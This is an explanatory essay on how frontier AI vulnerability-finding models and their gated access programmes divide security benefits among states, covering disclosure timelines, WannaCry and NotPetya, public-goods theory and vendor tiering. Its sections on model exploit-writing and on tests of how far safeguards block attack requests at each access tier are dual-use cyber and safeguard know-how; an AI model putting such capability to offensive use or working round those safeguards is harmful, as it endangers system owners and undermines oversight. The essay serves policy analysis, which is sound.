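# How the security benefits of frontier AI are divided among states that share the same software vulnerabilities

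## Background: software flaws, the models that find them and the states that host the developers

Software vulnerabilities are errors in programs that let someone make a computer do what its owner did not intend, such as hand over data or run a stranger's commands. Finding a serious one in well-tested software used to take specialists weeks. In 2026 AI models became able to do this in hours, across many programs at once. Companies in the United States and China make the strongest models, and the models best at finding flaws have gone first to selected users. The same software runs almost everywhere, so a flaw in a common operating system exposes both a hospital in Nairobi and a bank in New York.

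*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) finds that the restricted release of one model that finds software flaws made software security unequal between firms in different countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that access to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the government of the country where a model is made can withdraw that access. On this view, the states that control the technology get its security benefits while everyone else remains exposed. How far this is true depends on what happens between the discovery of a flaw and the point when a particular machine is protected from it.

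### The life of a flaw

FreeBSD is a free operating system that runs mostly on servers. About seventeen years ago, a programmer added code that helps a FreeBSD server check who is requesting files over a network. The code copied part of each request into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit. An overlong request spilled into neighbouring memory, and a sender who composed the excess carefully could take over the machine. The error went unnoticed until 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview, a model built by the American developer Anthropic, found it after several hours of scanning hundreds of files. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, describe the discovery in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

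Whoever finds a flaw has to tell someone who can fix it, without alerting people who would exploit it. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software), allows a fixed period for a fix, often 90 days, and then publishes the flaw. The deadline exists because a vendor might otherwise leave a secret flaw unfixed for years. Anthropic allows 90 days plus a further 45. Until publication, only the finder, the vendor and anyone they tell know about the flaw.

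The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps an international list that gives each publicly known vulnerability its own number, so that a vendor in one country and a network administrator in another can be sure they mean the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), participation is voluntary and authorised organisations, many of them vendors, assign the numbers. Although the list is international, the US Department of Homeland Security sponsors it, according to MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that helps to run it.

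On 24 March 2026 a FreeBSD developer wrote the fix, which adds the missing length check, and the project, which assigns its own CVE numbers, reserved CVE-2026-4747. Two days later the fix, the advisory and the CVE record all became public within about five hours. The corrected code entered the public source repository at 01:11 UTC with a note, FreeBSD's *rpcsec_gss* (2026), that briefly explains the flaw. The advisory from FreeBSD (2026) went out at 04:28 and lists every supported version of the system as affected. The CVE record followed at 06:21, according to the date stamp in GCVE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026), a European database's copy of the entry. MidnightBSD, a smaller operating system descended from FreeBSD, carries the same code, and its developers warned users the same day in MidnightBSD's *MNBSD-2026-12* (2026).

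A vendor's fix does not repair a server until the owner hears of it, installs it and usually restarts the system. Public records do not cover installation, and Mosk, whose study relies on them, cautions that the existence of a fix does not show whether or when users installed it.

An attacker can use a software flaw from when the faulty code ships until a machine's owner installs the fix. For most of that time, which was seventeen years in FreeBSD's case, anyone who finds the flaw privately can use it against every machine that runs the code, and defenders do not know what to look for. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers already use when it becomes public, though Carlini and colleagues use the word more loosely for any flaw that nobody had previously discovered. Mosk cites a finding by Jibunoh and colleagues that zero-days stay unpatched for a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, after someone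 detects the attack.

Owners then learn from the published advisory that they must update, and attackers learn where to look. In open-source software, attackers can compare the code before and after the repair line by line. Carlini and colleagues write that "the patch itself is a roadmap to the bug". Mosk cites 2012 research that found attacks on a vulnerability can rise by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Owners who were slow to update were protected by the time attackers needed to turn a fix into an exploit (working code that uses the flaw to attack a system).

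That time is shrinking. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws, filed in 2024 and 2025, in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers. The model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and, working alone, wrote successful exploits for more than half of those 40. The flaws had been public for over a year, so its training data may have included discussions of them. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the model writes equally sophisticated exploits for flaws that nobody had reported. Keeping quiet about fixes would hardly help, since owners who have not heard of a flaw have no reason to hurry to install the fix, and anyone who watches the source code can spot the repair.

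### What a model does with a program

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not train specifically to find software flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work unsupervised. To search a program, they place the model and the program's source code in an environment without internet access and give the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, predicts where it might fail and runs the program to check, repeating these steps until it either reports that it found nothing or describes a flaw and provides an exploit that demonstrates it. Many copies run in parallel on different files, starting with those the model has rated most likely to contain errors, such as files that process data from the internet. A final copy reads each report and filters out trivial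 ones.

One such search covered OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a 27-year-old flaw. The model can also search commercial software without the vendor's source code, by reconstructing a plausible version of it from the finished program that the company sells. This lets people look for flaws in commercial software without an invitation from the vendor.

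Attack and defence require the same skill because most of the work is the same. Anyone who wants to repair or exploit a flaw must find it, understand why the code fails and show that the failure is real. Exploits also help defenders by showing which flaws deserve attention first. Carlini and colleagues write that in the FreeBSD case, reading the code alone might have suggested that the system's standard protections would stop an attack, and only attempting one showed that none of them applied. Published accounts differ on how exposed a server was. FreeBSD states in its note on the fix that an attacker needs no login, while MidnightBSD writes in its advisory that an authenticated user could take over the system's core. The model and the maintainer both rated the flaw's severity as high, according to *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, Anthropic's record of the finding.

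A month before the release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic described its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview can both find and exploit flaws, so whether a search is defensive or offensive depends on who runs it and what they do with the report.

Much of this account comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. When Anthropic published its findings in April 2026, nearly all of the flaws were still secret because vendors had not yet repaired them. Outside sources have partly confirmed the account. FreeBSD credits the discovery to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude", and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged the model a step up from earlier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. For some of the secret findings, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints, short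 codes that reveal nothing about a document but will later let anyone check that it existed at the time.

### Who can run the models, and where they come from

Mythos Preview is a closed model, meaning that its parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay on servers controlled by the developer or a licensed cloud company. Customers send requests and receive answers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave selected organisations the model first, through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The developer of a closed model can turn customers away, watch for misuse and cut off access. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who pass its vetting.

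The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use, and nobody can recall the copies. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, is an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski give its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and report that it trailed the best closed models in British and American government tests of exploit-writing. At one byte per parameter, the parameters alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, so the free download is of little use to a ministry without a data centre.

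Frontier models, whether closed or open, need a great deal of computing power. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published an index of government-backed AI projects in April 2026 and updated it in August. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that 90% of the computing power for developing and deploying frontier AI is in the United States and China, and that companies there developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

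The 90% figure is dated and uncertain. CNAS took it from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, which estimated that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China held 15%. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of world capacity. Epoch AI considered the overall distribution broadly representative but has since retired the dataset. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a combined 82%. Ownership is even more concentrated, with five American companies holding an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

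Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China producer states, meaning that they host frontier developers and have legal power over them, including the power to decide who abroad may use their models. They call all other states dependent, "to varying degrees". South Korea, for example, has an open-weight model with 519 billion parameters, which according to CNAS a Korean consortium trained from scratch, though on American chips. Many other states have nothing comparable. Dependence does not follow alliances, since the term covers both Germany and Russia. Although China is a producer state, its firms could not use Mythos Preview, because Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from all its models.

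### Four things a state can receive

Sharing the security benefits of AI can mean handing over the model, its findings, the fixes, or the means to install them. These options differ in what they let a state do and in who has to agree to the sharing.

A state with access to the model can search any software it chooses for flaws, including software that no foreign company has a reason to examine, such as the program that runs its tax office or the control system of a local water utility. If the model is closed, the state keeps this ability only as long as the developer and the developer's government allow it.

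Findings are reports on particular flaws, and they are most valuable before publication. A government that learned of the FreeBSD flaw before 26 March could have taken vulnerable servers off the network or watched them for intruders, but it could also have used the flaw to break into someone else's servers. Because of this risk, those who hold unpublished findings share them sparingly, and they must trust a government more to give it a finding than to give it a fix.

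Fixes are the security benefit that spreads most easily between states. Anyone who could download FreeBSD's correction could use it without access to the model, even in countries where Anthropic does no business. But a fix exists only if somebody looked for the flaw and a vendor agreed to repair it. Those who have the model decide where to look, and they naturally start with the software they make or depend on.

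The means to install fixes are the most ordinary of the four. They include a list of which machines run which software, staff who can test an update, permission to interrupt a service, and money to replace equipment that its maker has abandoned. A seventeen-year-old flaw also affects releases that FreeBSD no longer supports, and anyone running one of them has to upgrade before an official update is of any use. No AI developer controls these means, and money for them need not come from a producer state. They may already be the scarcest of the four. Woodward and Rogoyski, whose main concern is access to the models, suggest that the immediate problem may be that frontier AI finds vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them.

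## What it means for vulnerability to be shared, and the argument that benefits are not

States share a vulnerability when each has at least one machine running the same flawed code. For about seventeen years, every country with a FreeBSD server running the faulty component shared that flaw, whether or not anyone there knew of it.

Sharing a vulnerability is different from exposure, threat and harm, though people easily confuse them. Exposure is how much unfixed software a state runs and how easily attackers can reach it. Threat depends on who wants to attack the state, and harm is the damage an attack does to it. Two states either share a flaw or do not, while exposure, threat and harm vary by degree. A ministry that has updated all but three of its ten thousand computers still shares the flaw with a neighbour that has updated none.

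### WannaCry, NotPetya and Costa Rica

On 12 May 2017, the ransomware WannaCry locked files on computers and demanded payment to release them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's National Audit Office on how the attack affected hospitals. WannaCry spread by itself through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days earlier, on 14 March. The spread of WannaCry comes close to showing directly that computers in at least 100 countries ran the same faulty code.

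Exposure varied a great deal even within one country. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of the 236 trusts that run England's public health services. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the hospitals could have installed the fix. NHS Digital, the health service's computing agency, had sent critical alerts in March and April but had no power to make a hospital act on them. Timing also mattered, since 29 of the 34 trusts were in two regions that the attack reached early in the day, before a researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more machines. The National Audit Office counted another 46 trusts that reported disruption without infection, some because they had shut down their email as a precaution.

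Forty-six days after the WannaCry attack, NotPetya used the same Windows flaw. Millions of systems still lacked the update that fixed it (Columbia SIPA, 2022). Both attacks relied on EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked.

NotPetya was aimed at a particular victim, whereas WannaCry's makers had not singled out the health service. The White House attributed NotPetya to the Russian military and described it as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. The attackers hid it in the update mechanism of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Computers in Brazil and Belgium had the same flaw as those in Ukraine, but the attack was not aimed at those countries. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) reports more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine, followed by infections in 64 other countries, including Russia.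 Axios's *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage fell on Ukraine.

Installing the March fix did not always protect a computer from NotPetya. Once inside a network, the program also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so the infection of one unpatched computer could spread to patched ones on the same network.

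The losses were just as uneven. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) uses company filings and news reports to put them at $670 million for the drug maker Merck, $400 million for FedEx and $300 million for the shipping company Maersk. The advertising company WPP lost only $15 million, because its systems were not fully integrated. The affected companies' customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion in profits, four times the direct losses, as orders went unfilled and goods sat in ports. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

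In 2022, a criminal group called Conti attacked more than 20 public institutions in Costa Rica, according to a security executive who spoke to Diálogo for *Costa Rica under cyberattack by Russian Conti gang*. The Finance Ministry's digital services went down on 18 April, which disrupted customs and tax collection for weeks. On 8 May the new president declared a state of emergency. teiss' *Costa Rica declares national emergency amid Conti cyberattacks* calls this probably the first such declaration by any government over a cyberattack, and adds that it let the president hire outside experts without waiting for the legislature. The gang reportedly wanted $10 million, but the outgoing president thought it aimed to destabilise the country during the handover of power, according to The Record's *Costa Rica’s new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022).

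Merck's customers could look for another supplier, and after NotPetya many customers of the affected companies did, but Costa Rican importers had no other customs office to use. This harm did not require a flaw that Costa Rica shared with anyone, since attackers can also enter with a stolen password. The emergency is evidence of how much harm an attack can do to a small state, but weak evidence of how much software that state has in common with others.

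### Software that only one state runs

M.E.Doc is an example of software that states mostly do not share. The Ukrainian government required companies to use it for tax reporting, and few people elsewhere had reason to install it. NotPetya reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. Other software may have only a single user, such as the program behind a national land registry or the ledger code that a domestic bank commissioned decades ago.

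A flaw in a program that only one registry uses threatens nobody else, so nobody else looks for it. Obscurity protects such programs less now that models can search them without the source code. *Mythos self-serving AI hype*, a sceptical essay, cites Clement Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, who argues that models like Mythos Preview help defenders more where source code is open and attackers more where it is proprietary. The registry's staff have the source code and could search it before an attacker does, if they have a capable model.

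But local programs usually run on top of shared ones. *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026), from Schneier on Security, carried a warning that October about two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. In the worst case, an attacker needs no login, and the attack takes effect before any of the website's own code runs. A ministry that wrote every line of its tax portal itself could still have been open to attack until it updated PHP. The policy journal Just Security makes a similar point about defence technology, which may depend on software that outsiders maintain.

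### Weakest links and best shots

A public good is something that people cannot stop others from using, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as the lowest stretch of a dyke does in a flood. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, so one success is enough for everyone.

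Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these ideas to computer systems. In his model each party *i* chooses a level of effort *xᵢ*. Each unit costs the party *cᵢ*, and a working system is worth *vᵢ* to it. The system works with probability *P(F)*, which rises with *F* but ever more slowly. Each party tries to maximise

*P(F) · vᵢ − cᵢ · xᵢ*

*F* is the largest individual effort for a best-shot good and the smallest for a weakest-link good. A party acting for itself stops when one more unit of effort would cost as much as the party gains from it. Parties with a higher ratio of value to cost, *v/c*, therefore want to exert more effort.

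Suppose that *P(F)* = 1 − e^(−*F*), a simple curve with diminishing returns, and that three states have benefit-to-cost ratios of 100, 10 and 2. Acting alone, they would stop at probabilities of 99%, 90% and 50%. If the good is best-shot, the state with the ratio of 100 makes all the effort and all three enjoy 99%. If it is weakest-link, no state gains by doing more than the state with the ratio of 2, and all three get 50% at most. Varian shows that when costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties join, because any newcomer may be the weakest.

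With a best-shot good, the one provider ignores what its work is worth to everyone else. If a hundred states all have a ratio of 2, one of them acting alone will stop at 50%, although the hundred together would gain from effort up to 99.5%. With a weakest-link good, every state has to contribute anyway, and 50% is the best they could reach even by agreement. Hirshleifer therefore concludes that voluntary provision falls further short for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* found the same pattern in laboratory experiments, with the most free riding under best-shot rules and the least under weakest-link ones.

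Finding a particular flaw is a best-shot task. According to SC Media's *Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China’s vulnerability law*, the cloud division of the Chinese company Alibaba reported a flaw in Log4j, a component of many programs, to its maintainer, the Apache foundation. That one report was enough to start the repair for users everywhere. Searching for flaws in general is closer to a sum, since each searcher may find something the others missed. Writing a fix is also a best-shot task, though usually only the software's maintainer can ship one.

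Installing a fix comes closest to a weakest-link task, but how close depends on how machines are connected. A hospital that had installed the March update was safe from WannaCry infection whatever its neighbours did, whereas one unpatched machine could let NotPetya bring down a whole company. A state that installs a fix keeps most of the benefit, and some reaches its trading partners. Economists call goods of this type weaker-link, meaning that the smallest contribution matters most but the others count too. *Transnational Public Goods (2001)* examines such goods among countries and finds that suitable institutions can make states cooperate more in providing them.

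On this theory, the states with the best models should find most of the vulnerabilities while everyone else free-rides on their fixes. The free riders do well as long as what they rely on is a public good. A published fix is a public good, but unpublished findings and closed models are not, because their holders can refuse to share them.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that the benefits of AI flaw-finding are unequal while the exposure is general rests on four premises.

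1. States run much of the same flawed software.
2. The best tools for finding flaws are made in very few states.
3. Those who control the tools can exclude others, and do.
4. What the excluded receive anyway (fixes, findings and substitute models) does not make up the difference.

Therefore the security benefits go mainly to the controllers, while the exposure stays general.

Woodward and Rogoyski come close to stating the whole argument. They write that AI's defensive advantage goes to those who can "access, afford and operate" the most capable systems. They liken a state that lacks such access to an underfunded organisation whose equipment is outdated and whose attackers improve while its defences do not.

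Premise 1 is true of the software that most states have in common, such as operating systems, browsers, network equipment and the components beneath local programs. WannaCry's spread is old but good evidence for this. More recently, Mosk notes that the first companies to receive Mythos Preview are among the largest producers of this kind of software. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

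A count of infected countries does not show how much of a state's software is shared with other states, though. China and Russia have large software and equipment makers of their own, and two states that use the same product may run versions with different flaws. The claim that "exposure stays general" is therefore accurate only for shared code, since a state that runs local programs is alone in being exposed to their flaws. This limits premise 1, but it does not make exclusion any less harmful, because nobody abroad will publish a fix for a program that nobody abroad uses.

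A critic can accept premise 2, that very few states make the best tools, and deny that it matters much. People in many countries were finding software flaws long before 2026. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) describes how much security depends on an international community of researchers who work outside the companies whose code they examine. Those researchers can now use open-weight models, and Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap between these and the best closed models is narrowing. A second-best tool may find most of the flaws a ministry needs to find. That depends on how far it is behind the best tools and on which tools attackers have.

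The exclusion in premise 3 did happen. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, reports that in spring 2026 finance officials and central bankers from countries including India, South Korea and Germany wanted Mythos Preview to repair their financial systems. Chatham House reports that by June a small number of mainly American organisations had access, along with the US government and a British institute, while most of the world did not. But access was already widening. OpenAI had granted the European Commission access to its own restricted model, and on 2 June Anthropic gave roughly 150 more organisations access, in over 15 countries. Companies that sell models have a commercial reason to give more customers access. If exclusion lasts only a few months after each release, premise 3 describes a temporary delay. The problem is more lasting if each new model starts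 the delay again, or if governments can withdraw access that companies have granted, as the United States temporarily did in June 2026 through export controls.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and the events of 2017 count against it. Microsoft released its fix to customers at home and abroad, and both Microsoft and the agency that had developed the exploit were American. Yet two American companies, Merck and FedEx, had the largest losses in Crosignani and colleagues' list. Being close to the source of the technology did not protect them. A company that had installed the update was safe from WannaCry, even on another continent. If installing fixes matters this much, an excluded state may lose little by getting the fix without the model.

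Two things could still make the difference large. The first is that excluded states learn of a flaw only when everyone else does, including the attackers. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) frames the complaint as a question of who gets early warning and who can prepare before risks spread. Varian's model suggests the second. When he adds an attacker, the outcome depends on each side's ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacks continue and the defender must work as hard as it can. Tools that make flaws cheaper to find lower the costs of anyone who has them. A state whose attackers have these tools, while its own defenders do not, could therefore move from the first situation to the second even if it installs every published fix.

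## Gated access: how companies chose who could use the strongest cyber models

The company that builds a new flaw-finding model largely determines whether attackers or defenders get it first. Differential access means deliberately controlling access so that defenders gain more from a model than attackers do. People were arguing for it before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They complained that developers withheld a capability whenever criminals might misuse it, without asking which defenders could have used it safely. Determined attackers may steal or build a comparable model anyway, and they will then face defenders who have never worked with one.

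### Three ways to favour defenders

A developer following the strategy can choose among three approaches, ranging from open to closed. Under Promote Access, the developer spreads the tool as widely as it can, which can include publishing the model itself, and may offer money or early access to defenders it particularly wants to reach. This approach suits a model that adds little to what attackers can already download.

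Under Manage Access, the developer unlocks more of the model for users it has checked, usually in tiers. A maker of operating systems might get full access, while a small security firm gets enough to prove that a flaw is real and the general public gets a version that refuses risky work. Under Deny by Default, only a few selected defenders can use the model or, in the extreme case, only the developer and governments. This policy is meant for models that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state, or that find and exploit flaws too fast for the usual process of private reporting and repair.

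Who gets access depends mainly on how capable the model is. The British AI Security Institute has a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model that reaches 2 in one kind of task and 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer then considers how well each defender could use and guard the model, and how much damage an attack on that defender would do. A large cloud company ranks high on both counts, while a rural water utility may be vital to its town but have nobody who could run the model. The developer's purpose matters too, since cleaning up open-source code calls for different users than protecting power grids does.

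Advocates of gated access acknowledge that strict gates favour organisations with money and staff. To address this, they propose choosing users whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security companies. A water utility, for example, then benefits without using the model itself, provided that its suppliers are among those chosen.

### How a company withholds part of a model

In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to those it had selected. By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly controlling what a model would do for each user instead. According to Anthropic's page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this restricted model and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public version has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas.

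OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the company asked three versions of its model for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit but refused to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, prepared the live attack and tested it on a local machine. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

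Anthropic ran a similar comparison on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). When the user of Claude Opus 5.5 had no approval, the safeguards stopped every attempt at the first prompt. With the lowest level of approval, the safeguards stopped 46 of the 50 attempts, and the other four succeeded. With the middle level, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

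Lower-tier approval made even less difference in OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for lower-tier users, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%.

Both companies tested their own products, mainly on techniques that attackers use. The tests provide little evidence of how well a lower tier would help a ministry search its own code. Anthropic told Help Net Security that its publicly available models can still search users' own source code for vulnerabilities.

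### Anthropic's gate, from April to November

Project Glasswing began on 7 April with twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The other eleven, all American, were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

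Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. It also did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous output. Anthropic described the matter as a security priority for democratic states and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group covered power, water, healthcare and communications, which were poorly represented in the first group, and that each organisation had to meet security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic declined to name the organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).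 Business Today (2026) listed India among the countries reached. The Financial Times also named Japan, South Korea and several European states. It reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

A week later Anthropic offered Glasswing members an upgrade to Mythos 5. An American export order made the model temporarily unavailable that month.

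Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a different route, which the company opened on 21 August. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they could not give the model their own instructions. Anthropic reasoned that most of the danger comes from users who can steer a model directly. It planned to let security companies build Mythos 5 into their products on the same principle.

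The largest change came on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then relaxed the safeguards on weaker models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, each of which includes a Mythos model:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Organisations and individuals can apply.
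- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users per organisation. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier.

Two days later, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that sends models and engineers to operators of critical infrastructure, along with a free service that regularly scans open-source projects. Anthropic runs the model for these scans and sends the findings to the projects, so they do not need access to the model.

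Prices fell as well. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. In late November, Mythos 5.2 started at $8 and $40, about a third as much.

### OpenAI's gate

OpenAI began with more users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April and planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Applicants had to prove who they were, and OpenAI monitored what they did. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that capabilities should reach defenders broadly while access grows with trust. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, reported in *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), OpenAI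 defended this policy against the narrower approach and rejected tight restriction "to a very small group of approved partners".

In the theory's terms, Glasswing was close to Deny by Default, and Trusted Access was a form of Manage Access. The two companies chose different approaches for models of similar strength. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a British government test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. There were too few attempts for this difference to mean much.

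As its models improved, OpenAI added narrower tiers. The GPT-5.5-Cyber preview of 7 May went only to defenders of critical infrastructure. By early June, OpenAI had also given the European Commission access to a restricted model. On 10 August, it divided its programme, by then called Daybreak, into Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for the specialised models. A few days earlier, it had delayed GPT-6 Astra, its next main model, because safety tests had revealed the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

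OpenAI has since released Astra to customers, but not all of them can use its cyber features. According to OpenAI's help pages at the end of November, Astra generally refuses the same requests from Daybreak Blue users as from any other customer. Only organisations with Daybreak Red approval can have these safeguards relaxed, and individuals cannot apply for Red. An independent researcher can therefore get relaxed safeguards on several other models but, with rare exceptions, not on Astra, OpenAI's flagship.

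GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk "Critical", above its predecessor's "High", and planned to extend access within weeks from selected customers to everyone with Red approval. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the limited initial release to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. At the end of November, access to the model still required a separate approval.

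| Date (2026) | Programme and model | States reached | Condition of entry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview | United States for all named partners; over 40 other organisations unnamed | Builds or maintains critical software | Anthropic |
| 14 April | Trusted Access for Cyber, GPT-5.4-Cyber | No country list | Identity checks and monitoring | Axios |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber preview | No country list | Defends critical infrastructure; stronger verification | OpenAI |
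| 2 June | Glasswing expansion, Mythos Preview | More than 15 countries | An attack on its code could be catastrophic; meets security requirements | Anthropic |
| 10 August | Daybreak Blue and Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber | No country list | Identity checks, secure accounts, legal attestations | OpenAI |
| 21 August | Scans by Mythos 5 | No country list | Business customer that scans its own code | Anthropic |
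| 6 October | Cyber Verification Program, Mythos 5.1 | No country list | Proofs that rise with the tier; US government takes part in top-tier reviews | Anthropic |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | No country list | Daybreak Red plus separate approval | OpenAI |

### What the selection rule gives a small state

For the June expansion, Anthropic looked for organisations whose code attackers could use to do catastrophic damage. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This rule depends on how many people rely on an organisation's code, wherever they live, and not on how badly a state needs help.

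Finding a particular flaw in shared software and writing its fix are best-shot tasks, meaning the outcome depends on the most successful single effort. If an AI developer can admit only a few hundred users, the maker of an operating system that runs in a hundred countries is therefore a good choice.

The same rule does little for software that only one state uses. Costa Rica has about five million inhabitants, so even an attack that stopped every computer in the country would affect only a twentieth of the 100 million people in Anthropic's figure. About sixteen countries, including China and Russia, have more than 100 million people. Elsewhere, an organisation can reach the figure only if people abroad rely on it. A Uruguayan company that supplied banking software to half of Latin America might reach it, but Uruguay's tax office could not, however poor its defences. Anthropic gave the number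 as an estimate for most partners, so a smaller organisation could still have been given access.

A small state with no major vendor therefore benefited through products made abroad. Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation had reason to search for vulnerabilities in the systems that its local programs ran on, but not in the programs themselves. Because Anthropic kept the June list of members secret, the state could not check whether the company that supplied its hospital records software was on it.

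The October rules are better for such a state because access depends on what an applicant does and how well it guards its accounts. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, a government security team can apply for Defense Access, and the company aims to answer in two days. The team has to verify its identity, describe its work and confirm that it takes basic precautions, such as using a second login step and replacing its access keys every week. An independent researcher can apply with a passport and a phone camera.

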